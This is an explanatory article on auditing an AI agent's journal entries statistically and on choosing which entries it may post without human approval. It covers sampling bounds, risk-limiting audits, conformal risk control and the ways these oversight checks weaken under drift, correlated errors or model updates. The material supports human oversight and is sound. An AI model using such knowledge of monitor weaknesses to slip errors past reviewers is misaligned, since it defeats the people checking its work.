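In the uneven ledger from the first section, 9,900 entries are for $1,000 each and 100 are for $401,000 each, so 99 errors could total $99,000 or $39.7 million, depending on which entries are wrong. A random sample of 300 entries contains about three of the large ones, so if a single large entry is wrong, the sample will miss it 97% of the time.

Monetary-unit sampling gives each dollar, instead of each entry, the same chance of selection. The company treats its ledger as a line of 50 million dollars and proceeds as follows:

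1. It sets the number of dollars to draw. An overstatement of $500,000 is 1% of the total, and 300 random dollars would all miss it with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. So it draws 300.
2. It divides $50 million by 300 to get an interval of $166,667.
3. It shuffles the entries and adds up a running total of their amounts.
4. It picks a random starting dollar within the first interval, say number 70,000, and then takes every 166,667th dollar after it.
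5. An accountant checks the whole of each entry that contains a selected dollar.

Suppose the shuffled list begins with a large entry covering dollars 1 to 401,000, followed by three small ones. The first two selected dollars, 70,000 and 236,667, both fall in the large entry. The next, 403,334, falls in the third small one.

In this ledger, monetary-unit sampling selects every entry of at least $166,667. The accountant would check all 100 large entries and about 59 of the small ones, which takes roughly eight hours instead of 15. The PCAOB wants auditors to individually examine any item for which they cannot accept sampling risk, such as one whose misstatement alone could reach the tolerable amount. Monetary-unit sampling does this automatically for the largest entries, but an entry of $100,000 still has a 40% chance of being left out of the sample.

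The tolerable amount should usually be smaller than materiality, because misstatements elsewhere add to those in the sampled entries. If the company reserves $200,000 of its $500,000 materiality for omissions and poor estimates, the limit for this test is $300,000 and the sample grows to 500 sampled dollars.

### When a sampled entry is wrong

Suppose the accountant finds one error, an invoice for $6,000 that the agent recorded as $10,000. The entry is overstated by 40% of its recorded amount, a share that auditors call its taint. The usual way to include it is the Stringer bound. According to *A representative sampling plan for auditing health insurance claims* (2007), this type of estimate combines the share of wrong items with the actual overpayments found. For monetary-unit sampling at 95% confidence, a common form is

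upper bound = interval × (3.00 + 1.75t₁ + 1.55t₂ + …)

where t₁ is the largest taint, t₂ the next largest, and so on. The numbers come from the upper bounds on the expected count of errors in a sample, which are 3.00 if the sample contains no errors, 4.75 if it contains one and 6.30 if it contains two. Each taint is multiplied by the corresponding increase. For the company this gives

$166,667 × (3.00 + 1.75 × 0.4) ≈ $617,000

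The bound is above $500,000, so the test fails. (Exact binomial limits in place of the rounded factors give about $612,000.)

This is weak evidence that the books are materially wrong. The best estimate of the overstatement is the interval times the taint, or about $66,700. Most of the $617,000 allows for errors that a sample of this size could have missed.

The PCAOB asks auditors to make such a projection, compare it with the tolerable amount and use judgment about the remaining risk. In its example, a projection of $10,000 against a limit of $50,000 can be reassuring. The company's projection is an even smaller share of its limit, so an auditor might accept a result that the Stringer bound rejects. The standard also permits nonstatistical samples, for which nobody can calculate a bound. A company that wants to state a number with 95% confidence has to use the stricter test, the Stringer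 bound.

If a sample passes only when it contains no errors, acceptable books will often fail. For example, if fully wrong entries make up $100,000 of the $50 million, a fifth of the threshold, a sample of 300 dollars will include at least one of them 45% of the time. A company that expects a few errors should plan a larger sample. A sample of 370 dollars would have passed despite the 40% error, and a sample of 475 would pass despite any single overstatement of up to 100%.

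Correcting the invoice removes only $4,000 from the bound. It is more useful to find out why the agent misread it, correct every other error with the same cause, and then draw a new sample.

### A bound with a proof

Auditors have used the Stringer bound since 1963 without a proof that it works. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (2021) reports that the bound performs well in practice and is known to fail only at confidence levels below 50%, which no auditor would use. It was still unknown whether the bound could fail at higher levels.

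Norbert Gaffke proposed a newer alternative in 2005, and Vlassis and Thomas proved it valid in 2026, according to *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026). To calculate the upper bound, software adds one imaginary taint of 100% to the 300 taints. It gives these 301 values random weights that sum to one, calculates the weighted average, and repeats this many times with new weights. The bound is the 95th percentile of these averages.

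If every entry is either right or completely wrong, Gaffke's bound is the same as the one from the exact binomial method behind the zero-error bound. For the company's sample, with 299 taints of zero and one of 40%, it is 1.16% of $50 million, or about $581,000. The test still fails, but the bound is lower than Stringer's. In simulations by Ming and colleagues, Gaffke's interval was also the shortest of those they compared.

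The proof requires independent draws, and *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (2026) requires them too. Taking every 166,667th dollar does not produce independent draws, so the company would have to draw each dollar separately. It should check all the large entries first, because separate draws can miss them.

Gaffke's bound also assumes that no entry is overstated by more than its recorded amount. Swapping the debit and credit violates this assumption, so the company would have to double the bound unless its harness sets which account is debited and which is credited.

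### Stopping early

Checking more entries after a failed test raises the chance of wrongly passing the books. Suppose fully wrong entries make up exactly 1% of the ledger's value. The accountant samples 300 dollars and passes the books if there are no errors. If that test fails, the accountant extends the sample to 475 dollars and allows one error, and if that fails too, extends it to 630 and allows two. Each rule by itself would wrongly pass these books just under 5% of the time. Together they pass them 9.2% of the time, because the accountant has three chances to pass them.

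*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar effect in 100 simulated audits of wildlife records from Kenya. Its model-based intervals had a nominal confidence of 95.5%. They contained the true value at the planned stopping point in 96 of the audits, but at every check along the way in only 71. An auditor who watches such an interval and stops when it looks good cannot claim the nominal confidence.

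*RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) describes risk-limiting audits, in which election officials draw paper ballots at random and update a lower limit on the reported winner's share after each one. They confirm the result when the limit passes one half. If it never does, they end up counting every ballot.

If the reported winner actually lost, the chance that the audit wrongly confirms the result is at most the risk limit, for example 5%. This holds no matter how often officials check the evidence, because the confidence limits are valid for all sample sizes at once. Statisticians call such a series of limits a confidence sequence. Officials may also keep sampling after they have enough evidence, or switch to a full count at any time, without raising the risk.

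### Risk-limiting financial audits

Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, extended the idea to ledgers, where entries have different values and can be partly wrong. Let π(i) be entry i's share of the total recorded value and f(i) its misstatement as a share of its recorded amount. The misstated share of the ledger is then

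m* = Σ π(i) f(i)

The audit must produce an interval for m* that is no wider than a chosen ε and contains the true value with probability at least 1 − δ.

The method treats the audit as a series of bets. A simplified version for the company tests the claim that at least 1% of the ledger's value is overstated. The accountant starts with one point and draws dollars independently. After checking an entry with taint f, the accountant multiplies the points by

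1 − 0.9 × (f − 0.01)

A correct entry multiplies the accountant's points by 1.009, a 40% overstatement by 0.649, and a completely wrong entry by 0.109. If the claim is true, the average taint is at least 1%, so the average multiplier is at most one and the points do not tend to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching 20 points is then at most one in 20. If the accountant reaches 20, the company can reject the claim with 95% confidence and stop sampling.

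In the example with one 40% error, the accountant has about 9.5 points after 300 draws. Instead of failing the books, the accountant continues and reaches 20 after another 84 clean draws. The method costs somewhat more than a fixed sample of exactly the right size:

| Errors in the sample | Draws needed with betting | Smallest fixed sample that passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 335 | 300 |
| One overstatement of 40% | 384 | 370 |
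| One overstatement of 100% | 583 | 475 |

But a company that chooses a fixed sample has to know in advance which row will apply. The stake, here 0.9, can change between draws as long as the accountant sets it before seeing the next entry. With the highest stake allowed, about 1.01, the accountant would reject the claim after 299 clean draws, the same number as with the zero-error bound, but one completely wrong entry would permanently reduce the points to zero.

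Shekhar and colleagues run this game for every possible value of m* at once. The interval consists of the values whose points have stayed below 1/δ. For a value m, the points after draw t are

W_t(m) = W_{t−1}(m) × (1 + λ_t(m) × (Z_t − μ_t(m)))

Here λ_t is the stake, and μ_t(m) is m minus the misstatement already found. Z_t is π(i)f(i) ÷ q(i), where q(i) is the chance of drawing entry i. Dividing by q(i) keeps the estimate unbiased when some entries are more likely to be drawn than others. No entry is drawn twice, so a complete audit gives the exact total misstatement. Before then, the total is certain to be at least what the accountant has found and at most that amount plus all the unchecked value.

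In simulated ledgers of 200 transactions, sampling transactions in proportion to their value required far fewer checks than giving each one the same chance of selection. Without the firm limits, equal-chance sampling required checking all 200. Sampling by value had a similar advantage on 250 house sales with invented misstatements.

These savings may not carry over to a real close. The main simulations aimed for an interval 5% wide. On the company's ledger, that is $2.5 million, five times its threshold. Some simulated entries were also misstated by 40 to 50% of their value. When a ledger has few errors and the limit is 1%, samples contain much less information, as the 335 draws in the table show.

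### Using AI scores to check fewer entries

Before the audit starts, an AI model can score every entry for how wrong it looks. The most direct use of the scores is to draw entries in proportion to value times score. In simulations by Shekhar and colleagues where every score was within 10% of the true misstatement, this method needed fewer checks than drawing by value alone. However, it requires a known limit on how wrong the scores can be, which a company does not have for a model judging new invoices.

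The safer way to use the scores is to leave the draw alone and adjust the estimate. If the drawn entry scores higher than the draw's average, it is probably unusually suspicious, so the software lowers the estimate slightly. If it scores lower, the software raises the estimate slightly. These adjustments average zero whatever the scores are, so bad scores cannot bias the result. Statisticians call this a control variate. The software uses earlier draws to decide how much weight to give the scores, and gives them little if they do not predict what the accountant finds.

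If the scores have a correlation of ρ with the misstatements, using them with the best weight removes a share ρ² of the variance. The scores for the house sales had correlations of about 0.71 and 0.82, which would remove about half and two thirds of the variance. As expected, the more accurate scores reduced the number of checks more.

Scores for silent errors could be much less accurate. If the scoring model resembles the agent, it will probably give low scores to the errors that the agent and its reviewers missed. The guarantee would still hold, but the accountant would save little or no work.

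Lin and colleagues later compared several methods on 33,403 wildlife labels, with the aim of estimating the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points. Their own method predicts the errors in each group of records and sends more checks to large groups with uncertain predictions. Each check then corrects the prediction, so poor predictions widen the interval without making it invalid. The median numbers of labels that an expert had to check were:

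| Method | Labels checked |
|---|---|
| New method, checks directed by predictions | 603 |
| New method, random checks | 814 |
| 2023 method, random checks with a control variate | 2,016 |
| 2023 method, checks in proportion to predicted error | More than 5,000 |
| Fixed sample with a standard guaranteed bound | 4,154 |

On one data set, of names in text, the new method needed a median of 281 checks, compared with 233 for the 2023 method with a control variate. But the 2023 method failed to reach the target within 5,000 checks in about a quarter of the runs.

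The company can't take its sample sizes from these numbers either. Two percentage points in either direction would be $1 million on its ledger, and the comparison counted every label equally, whereas ledger entries differ in value. The comparison is more useful as evidence that the choice of method can change the amount of work several times over, even among methods with valid guarantees.

### Direction of testing

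Neither sampling nor reviewing posted entries can reveal omissions. The PCAOB therefore tells auditors to look for omissions in a source that includes the missing items. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) similarly proves that labels on the items a search system included cannot certify what it left out.

The list to draw from depends on the error:

| Draw from | Compare with | Errors it can reveal |
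|---|---|---|
| Posted entries | Invoices, contracts and delivery records | Overstatements, duplicates and invented entries |
| Supplier invoices or delivery records | The ledger | Omitted or understated purchases |
| Payments made after month-end | Liabilities at month-end | Debts missing from the books |
| Shipping documents | Recorded sales | Omitted sales |

For example, the company has 1,430 delivery records up to 31 March. An accountant draws 300 at random and finds a correct invoice entry or accrual for every one. With 95% confidence, at most 12 of the 1,430 deliveries are missing from the ledger or recorded incorrectly. This exact bound is lower than the simple formula's because the sample covers a fifth of the list. At $5,000 each, 12 such deliveries would total $60,000.

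To catch understated entries, the company also needs to sample from supplier invoices. If the agent records a $90,000 invoice as $900, monetary-unit sampling of the ledger has only a 0.5% chance of selecting the entry, because the chance is proportional to the recorded amount. Sampling the invoices by their own amounts, with the same interval, raises the chance to 54%.

The source list has to be complete too. If the agent manages the inbox and files an invoice in the wrong folder, a list drawn from the accounts folder will omit it. Bank payments are a better source because the bank keeps the list, but a debt appears there only once the company has paid it.

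### Mistakes in the check itself

All these bounds assume that the accountant recognises every error in the sample. The PCAOB calls the risk of missing one "nonsampling risk". A larger sample does not remove this risk, since an auditor could examine every item and still overlook a misstatement. The PCAOB has amended its paragraph on this risk, effective 15 December 2026.

If the accountant misses a share m of the errors, each draw reveals an error with probability p(1 − m) instead of p, so the bound must be divided by 1 − m. With a miss rate of 20%, 300 apparently clean entries limit the number of errors to 124 instead of 99. The dollar bound rises from $500,000 to $625,000, and the company must sample 375 dollars instead of 300 to bring it back to $500,000.

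The miss rate is uncertain, but it can be measured by seeding errors. A low rate is easier to achieve for 300 entries than for 10,000, because the accountant has time to open every document and a second accountant can repeat the work independently.

### Clustered errors and later months

Repeated errors, such as the same mistake on every invoice from one supplier, do not weaken the bound, because it relies on the sample being drawn at random. If 100 of the 10,000 entries are wrong, a random sample of 300 misses all of them about 4.7% of the time, whether they come from one supplier or a hundred.

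The accountant does have to select entries individually. Suppose the ledger consists of 100 batches of 100 entries, and the accountant saves time by checking three whole batches. That is also 300 entries, but if all the errors are in one batch, the accountant will miss them 97% of the time.

Random sampling can also reveal a repeated error that comparisons with earlier periods miss. For example, an agent might record $5,000 of repairs as machinery every month for each of ten suppliers. These entries make up $50,000 of the month's $50 million, so a random sample of 300 individual dollars has a 26% chance of including at least one dollar from them. If the company draws a new sample every month, the chance rises to 97% over 12 months.

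The company can also combine clean samples from different months. If all 3,600 dollars drawn during a year are clean, it can bound the overstatement in the year's $600 million of entries at about $500,000, the same amount as for one month. This works because it sampled every month in that total.

A random sample drawn from all of March's entries can bound the error rate for March but not, by itself, for April, because no April entry could have been selected. Letting the agent post alone in April because of March's sample means assuming that the new entries, and the agent's handling of them, resemble the old ones. That assumption could be wrong, since the model, the invoices or the account numbers may change on 1 April.

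## Choosing which entries an agent may post without approval

To let the agent post without approval in April, the company needs a rule for deciding, before each new entry posts, whether a person must review it. Software gives each proposed entry that passes the harness's checks a risk score between 0 and 1. Entries at or below a threshold post automatically, and the rest go to a person. The company has to choose how to score entries and where to set the threshold.

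### Why stated confidence is not an error probability

The easiest way to score entries is to ask the agent how sure it is of each one. The company could then send any entry below 95% to a person. Whether this works depends on two separate properties of the scores. They are calibrated if they match how often the entries are right, so that 95% of entries scored at 95% are correct. They discriminate if correct entries tend to score higher than wrong ones. An agent that gets 2% of its entries wrong and reports 98% confidence for every entry is calibrated, but no threshold can separate its errors from the rest.

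Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, examined 10,705 answers, mostly to reading questions, from a model with two billion parameters. The model's stated confidence took only eight different values. It was among the best calibrated of the eight scores they compared, but it was barely better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones. Almost all the answers passed a 50% confidence threshold, and 82% of those were right, compared with 80% of all answers.

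A simple classifier trained on the model's internal state was much worse calibrated but far more useful. At the same threshold, 95% of the answers it accepted were right, and it accepted 76% of all the right ones. A company can fix calibration afterwards by relabelling the scores, but this leaves their order unchanged, so it can't improve how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. The test used one small model and mostly one kind of question, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a frontier model would perform in a ledger.

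Jin, Wang and colleagues at the bank OCBC found similar evidence when they had two models extract fields from invoices and advertising orders (*Perception, Layout, and Validation*, 2026). The models' own confidence signals separated correct from incorrect fields with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing. Asking a model five times and counting how often its answers agreed didn't help, because many of the errors recurred each time.

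A score based on evidence other than the model's own assessment had an AUROC above 0.9. It used how legible the text is, whether the value sits where similar documents have it, whether net plus tax equals the total, and whether a second model reads the same value. When up to 10% of accepted fields were allowed to be wrong, this score raised the share of fields that could skip review from at most 7% to between 49% and 72%.

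A 10% error rate for each field is far too high for a ledger, and the error rate for whole entries can be much higher. If an entry depends on six fields and each is independently wrong 10% of the time, only 53% of entries have all six right. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) therefore defines confidence as the probability that all the critical facts in a document are correct. A posting score must also cover the choice of accounts, since an agent can read an invoice perfectly and still debit the wrong account.

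### Ranking by the amount at stake

The probability of an error also doesn't reflect its size. In the uneven ledger from the first section, suppose a $1,000 entry has a 2% chance of being wrong and a $401,000 entry has a 0.1% chance. Ranking by probability sends the small entry to a person first. Multiplying each probability by the amount gives expected errors of $20 and $401, so ranking by expected error sends the large entry first.

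In *CASEL*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in a simulation with 120,000 agent actions in each of 20 runs. When the gate ranked actions by probability of failure, at least one serious failure got through in 14.75% of tasks. Ranking by probability times consequence reduced this to 5.82% with the same amount of computing, but sent 12.6% of actions to a person instead of 6.9%. CASEL itself also accounts for the resources each kind of check requires and whether an action can be undone. With it, serious failures got through in 7.02% of tasks, slightly more than with probability times consequence, but only 8.7% of actions needed approval.

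The simulation assumed, among other things, that human approval removes 96% of failures. When Zhang and colleagues halved the effectiveness of every check, CASEL's failure rate tripled to 21%, but it still did better than ranking by probability alone. The results therefore support including consequences more strongly than they support any specific percentage. For a ledger, the measure of consequence should be the possible misstatement, not the recorded amount, because a $90,000 invoice that the agent misreads as $900 looks harmless.

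### Conformal risk control, step by step

Whatever the score, someone has to turn it into a threshold. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) does this without assuming that the score is calibrated or even good. A bad score only reduces how much can post automatically. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, applied the method to an agent that operates phone apps, and the same rule works for journal entries:

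1. Draw *n* recent entries at random and have accountants re-derive each one from its documents. Judge the agent's original proposal, before any reviewer corrected it.
2. For each possible threshold, give an entry a loss of 1 if it is wrong and would have posted automatically, and 0 otherwise. The observed loss is the average over all *n* entries.
3. Choose the loosest threshold for which

(n ÷ (n + 1)) × observed loss + 1 ÷ (n + 1) ≤ target

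4. Keep the agent, the score and the threshold fixed, and apply them to new entries.

The left side equals the number of wrong automatic entries plus one, divided by *n* + 1. Suppose the company checks 1,000 entries, of which 20 are wrong, and its target is 0.5%:

| Threshold | Entries that would post automatically | Wrong among them | (Wrong + 1) ÷ 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 400 | 1 | 0.20% |
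| 0.10 | 600 | 3 | 0.40% |
| 0.15 | 700 | 4 | 0.50% |
| 0.20 | 800 | 7 | 0.80% |
| 1.00 | 1,000 | 20 | 2.10% |

The company picks a cutoff of 0.15 so that at most four of the checked entries are both wrong and eligible to post automatically. If it has checked fewer than 199 entries, the one error added to the count is enough to exceed the 0.5% limit, and no entries may post automatically.

The company adds one because nobody knows yet whether the next entry is wrong. If that entry and the 1,000 are interchangeable, it is equally likely to be any of the 1,001. At the loosest threshold where at most five of the 1,001 are both wrong and posted automatically, the chance that the new entry is one of them is at most 5 in 1,001, just under 0.5%. The company can't calculate this threshold without knowing whether the new entry is wrong, so it counts the entry as an automatic error. This can only make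 its own threshold stricter, and a stricter threshold never adds automatic errors.

### What the 0.5% covers

The guarantee limits wrong automatic entries as a share of all entries, including those that people review. For the illustrative company's 10,000 monthly entries, the expected number of wrong automatic entries is at most 50 a month. Fifty errors would be about 0.7% of automatic entries if 70% of all entries post automatically, but 5% if only 10% do.

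At a setting of 1%, Feng and colleagues' formula limits harmful actions to 1% of all proposed actions, although they write that it keeps them to 1% of autonomous actions on average. An agent that carries out a fifth of its proposals could therefore do harm in 5% of the actions it takes.

Zhenpeng Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, points out that a system can meet a limit on the share of all decisions that are both automated and wrong by automating nothing. Li therefore also requires a minimum automated share. If at least half of all ledger entries must post automatically, a 0.5% limit implies an error rate of at most 1% among those entries.

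*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit that the guarantee is also an average over the possible sets of checked entries. A company whose set contains unusually few errors will choose too loose a threshold and exceed its target. In Li's tests on security alerts, the share of wrong automatic decisions stayed within the target in about 90% of the configurations, which is consistent with a guarantee on the average. A company that wants 95% confidence that its own threshold meets the target has to be stricter. For a single threshold fixed in advance, it can then allow only one wrong automatic entry among 1,000 checked entries, instead of four.

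Counting errors gives a $10 error the same weight as a $10,000 one, but the method works with any loss that stays between 0 and 1 and never falls as the threshold loosens. If no automatic entry can be wrong by more than $1,000, the company can define the loss as the misstatement divided by $1,000. With the same target, the automatic entries among the 1,000 checked may contain up to $4,005 of misstatements in total. The expected misstatement is then at most $5 per entry, or $50,000 a month, which is a tenth of the materiality threshold. Capping recorded amounts doesn't guarantee the $1,000 limit, because an entry can understate the correct amount by more than that.

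### When new entries stop resembling old ones

All of this depends on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the checked entries together with the new ones must not change their statistics. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) also requires any model involved in the loss to stay fixed. A model update can break the guarantee even if the invoices don't change, because the new version may make different errors and assign different scores.

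The mix of entries can change too. Suppose that, at the chosen threshold, 0.3% of entries from known suppliers are wrong and posted without approval, compared with 3% of entries from new suppliers. If new suppliers account for 5% of entries, the overall rate is 0.44%. If the company then buys another business and that share rises to 30%, the overall rate becomes 1.11%, more than twice the target, even though the rate for each type of supplier hasn't changed. The mix also changes at quarter-end. Entries checked in January and February include no quarterly tax adjustments, so they can't show whether a threshold based on them is safe for the adjustments posted in March.

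Repeated templates are hard to notice and can make a sample of checked entries less informative than its size suggests. A thousand checked entries may come from only 50 suppliers, and if the agent misreads one supplier's layout, it probably misreads all of that supplier's invoices. If each supplier sends 20 invoices and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.8, the usual correction divides 1,000 by 1 + 19 × 0.8. This makes the sample equivalent to about 62 independent entries, fewer than the 199 needed for a 0.5% target.

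Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, measured the effect of ignoring this. They were studying how much of the evaluation of AI agents a judge model could take over. In one data set, agents had attempted the same 32 tasks many times, with a correlation of 0.80 between attempts at the same task. A method that treated the attempts as independent approved 98% automation with an error limit of 20%. When Gan and colleagues redrew the tasks at random, the error rate exceeded that limit in 17.5% of the redraws instead of the intended 5%. They saw this failure in only one data set and couldn't reproduce it in simulations.

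One remedy is to resample whole tasks and accept a threshold only if its error rate stays within the limit in nearly all the resamples. A company would resample suppliers instead of tasks. In simulations, the error rate of the accepted threshold exceeded the limit in at most 1% of trials, even with only 20 tasks. Methods with exactly proven guarantees approved nothing on any of the seven real data sets.

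There are two reasons for caution in a ledger. First, if the checked entries below a threshold contain no errors, no resample of them will either, so the threshold passes even if those entries come from very few suppliers. Second, most of the automation that Gan and colleagues could approve rejected failed work. They could rarely approve automation that released work as correct, which is what automatic posting does.

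### When to recalibrate

The company should recalibrate before it changes the model, the model's instructions or tools, or the score, and whenever it renumbers its accounts or takes on a new kind of entry. Until it has recalibrated, people should approve any entries the existing calibration doesn't cover. For instance, the company can always require approval for a new supplier's first few invoices.

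Checking a model update takes relatively little work because the accountants have already worked out the right answers for 1,000 entries. The company can run the new version on the same documents and compare its entries with those answers. This requires that the documents still resemble current ones and that the agent can't find the answers in its history. The company also may not keep trying new versions on the same entries until one passes.

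Evidence from past checks can also become less reliable when nobody deliberately changes anything. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) lowers the risk limit by an allowance for possible change for every period since the last check. Without any allowance, its rule automated 84.4%, 67.4% and 81.3% of cases in three historical data sets. With an allowance of 2.5% per period, the shares fell to 5.4%, 5.4% and 59.5%. The illustrative company could apply the idea by assuming that its rate of automatic errors rises by at most 0.05 percentage points a month. After four months, its 0.5% target would shrink to 0.3%, and it could accept at most two wrong automatic entries among the 1,000 checked, instead of four.

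*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) instead adjusts the threshold after each audit, dividing each error found by the chance that an audit would have caught it. If accountants recheck a random 3% of automatic entries, each error they find counts as about 33. The method keeps the error rate from drifting far above or below the target. If a company's agent improved, the threshold would loosen until errors rose back to the target, so the company should choose a rate it would accept permanently.

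Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, address models that keep learning while in use. For each candidate threshold, their method runs a series of bets like those in the risk-limiting audits in the previous section. It always uses the loosest threshold whose bets have earned enough points. If errors become more common as the risk score rises and the model changes only gradually, the limit holds at every moment, apart from a margin that shrinks as outputs accumulate. In 480 simulated streams and five tests with live training, the method was the only one of ten that always stayed within the limit without refusing to act.

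The method needs a program that can check whether each output is right, though. No such program exists for a ledger, and if one did, the harness could use it to block the wrong entries. The method's standard stakes are also very small when the target is low. With the paper's 15 thresholds and a 5% allowance for error, approval takes about 2,200 correct outputs in a row at a 5% target and about 245,000 at a 0.5% target, which is two years of the illustrative company's entries. The largest stake the paper permits would reduce the 245,000 to about 2,500, but a wrong entry would then lose far more points.

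### How many checked entries a stronger promise needs

Conformal risk control works with 1,000 checked entries because it guarantees only an average error rate. Suppose the company instead wants 95% confidence that the error rate among automatic entries is at most 0.5%. Cho and Sun (2026) proved in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* that, in the worst case, this kind of guarantee requires a minimum number of expert checks, however many extra times the company runs its AI. That minimum grows with the inverse square of the margin between the true error rate and the limit.

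Their proof contains a formula that gives actual numbers. If the company also wants a 95% chance that a good enough rule is approved, the minimums are:

| True error rate among automatic entries | Checks needed, at least | Hours at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 3,440 | 172 |
| 0.40% | 24,600 | 1,230 |

An agent that only just meets the standard needs a very large number of checks before it can be approved. For one that almost never errs, about 600 checks without an error are enough to establish a 0.5% limit, provided the rule was fixed in advance. The number of checks needed also depends on the formula. Zhang and colleagues used a general inequality whose safety margin alone was about one percentage point with 40,000 checked records, so they could not have approved any rule at 0.5%.

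Cho and Sun tested their method on 8,495 questions about financial reports. One model answered each question, a stronger model scored the answer and gave feedback, and the first model could revise up to ten times. The method had to keep errors to at most 5% of released answers, with 90% confidence. With 1,000 checks, it released no answers in 27 of 30 trials, and on average it released 2.5% of answers. With 5,000 checks, it released 24.17% of answers, and about 1.2% of those were wrong.

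A shortcut without expert checks released far more answers. It accepted any answer that the second model scored at 0.95 or higher five times in a row, which covered 76.9% of the questions, but 5.72% of the accepted answers were wrong. The expert checks therefore provided a limit on errors that the AI's own scores could not, but with much less automation. The "experts" here were benchmark answers with corrected grading, whereas real accountants would make mistakes.

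None of these studies tested its method on a live ledger. Jin and colleagues came closest, but the models in their study only extracted fields from public invoices and didn't post anything.

### Whether the time saved is worth it

Alyona Mysko's warning that checking every line saves nothing can be put in numbers. Take the threshold of 0.15 from the table above. Of the month's 200 wrong entries, 40 would post automatically and 160 would go to reviewers, who miss 10%. At three minutes per entry:

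| Entries that people check | Hours a month | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 200 |
| The riskiest 3,000 | 150 | 56 |
| All 10,000 | 500 | 20 |

Checking the riskiest 3,000 entries removes 144 errors and takes about an hour per error. Checking the other 7,000 takes 350 hours and removes 36 more, which is nearly ten hours per error. Ten hours of an accountant's time may well cost more than the error if the automatic entries are small, but it may cost less if they include large ones.

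Reviewers can also introduce errors by changing correct entries. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends that companies measure how often this happens. If reviewers wrongly changed 0.5% of the correct entries they checked, a full review would introduce 49 new errors and a review of the riskiest 3,000 entries would introduce 14. The total would then be 69 errors with the full review and 70 with the partial one, so the extra 350 hours would reduce the total by only one error. The 0.5% rate is hypothetical, but a company can measure its own by having a second accountant recheck some of the corrections.

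Among thresholds that meet the risk limit, the same paper trades off three costs: those of errors that post automatically, errors that remain after review, and the review itself. If no threshold meets the limit, the system doesn't qualify to post without approval, and nobody may relax the threshold after seeing the test errors.

Some finance chiefs report savings even though they still review everything. Aaron Levine, CFO of Prophix, which sells planning and finance software, told CFO Upside that people approve every action his forecasting agents take, and that his team reviews automated bank reconciliations in minutes. The savings come from preparation that people no longer do. But reviewers can't re-derive each match in minutes, so the share of errors they miss matters more than how fast they work.

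Automatic posting also requires ongoing work. Each time the company recalibrates with new documents, checking 1,000 entries takes 50 hours, or about 17 hours a month if it recalibrates quarterly. Checking a monthly sample of 300 posted entries adds 15 hours. Mysko notes that a finance team that builds its own agents also has to maintain them.

Calibration takes nearly as long for a small company as for a large one. A firm with 500 entries a month can check all of them in 25 hours. Posting 70% automatically would save 17.5 hours a month, so the firm would need about three months to recover the 50 hours spent on calibration, and one new kind of invoice could require it to calibrate again.
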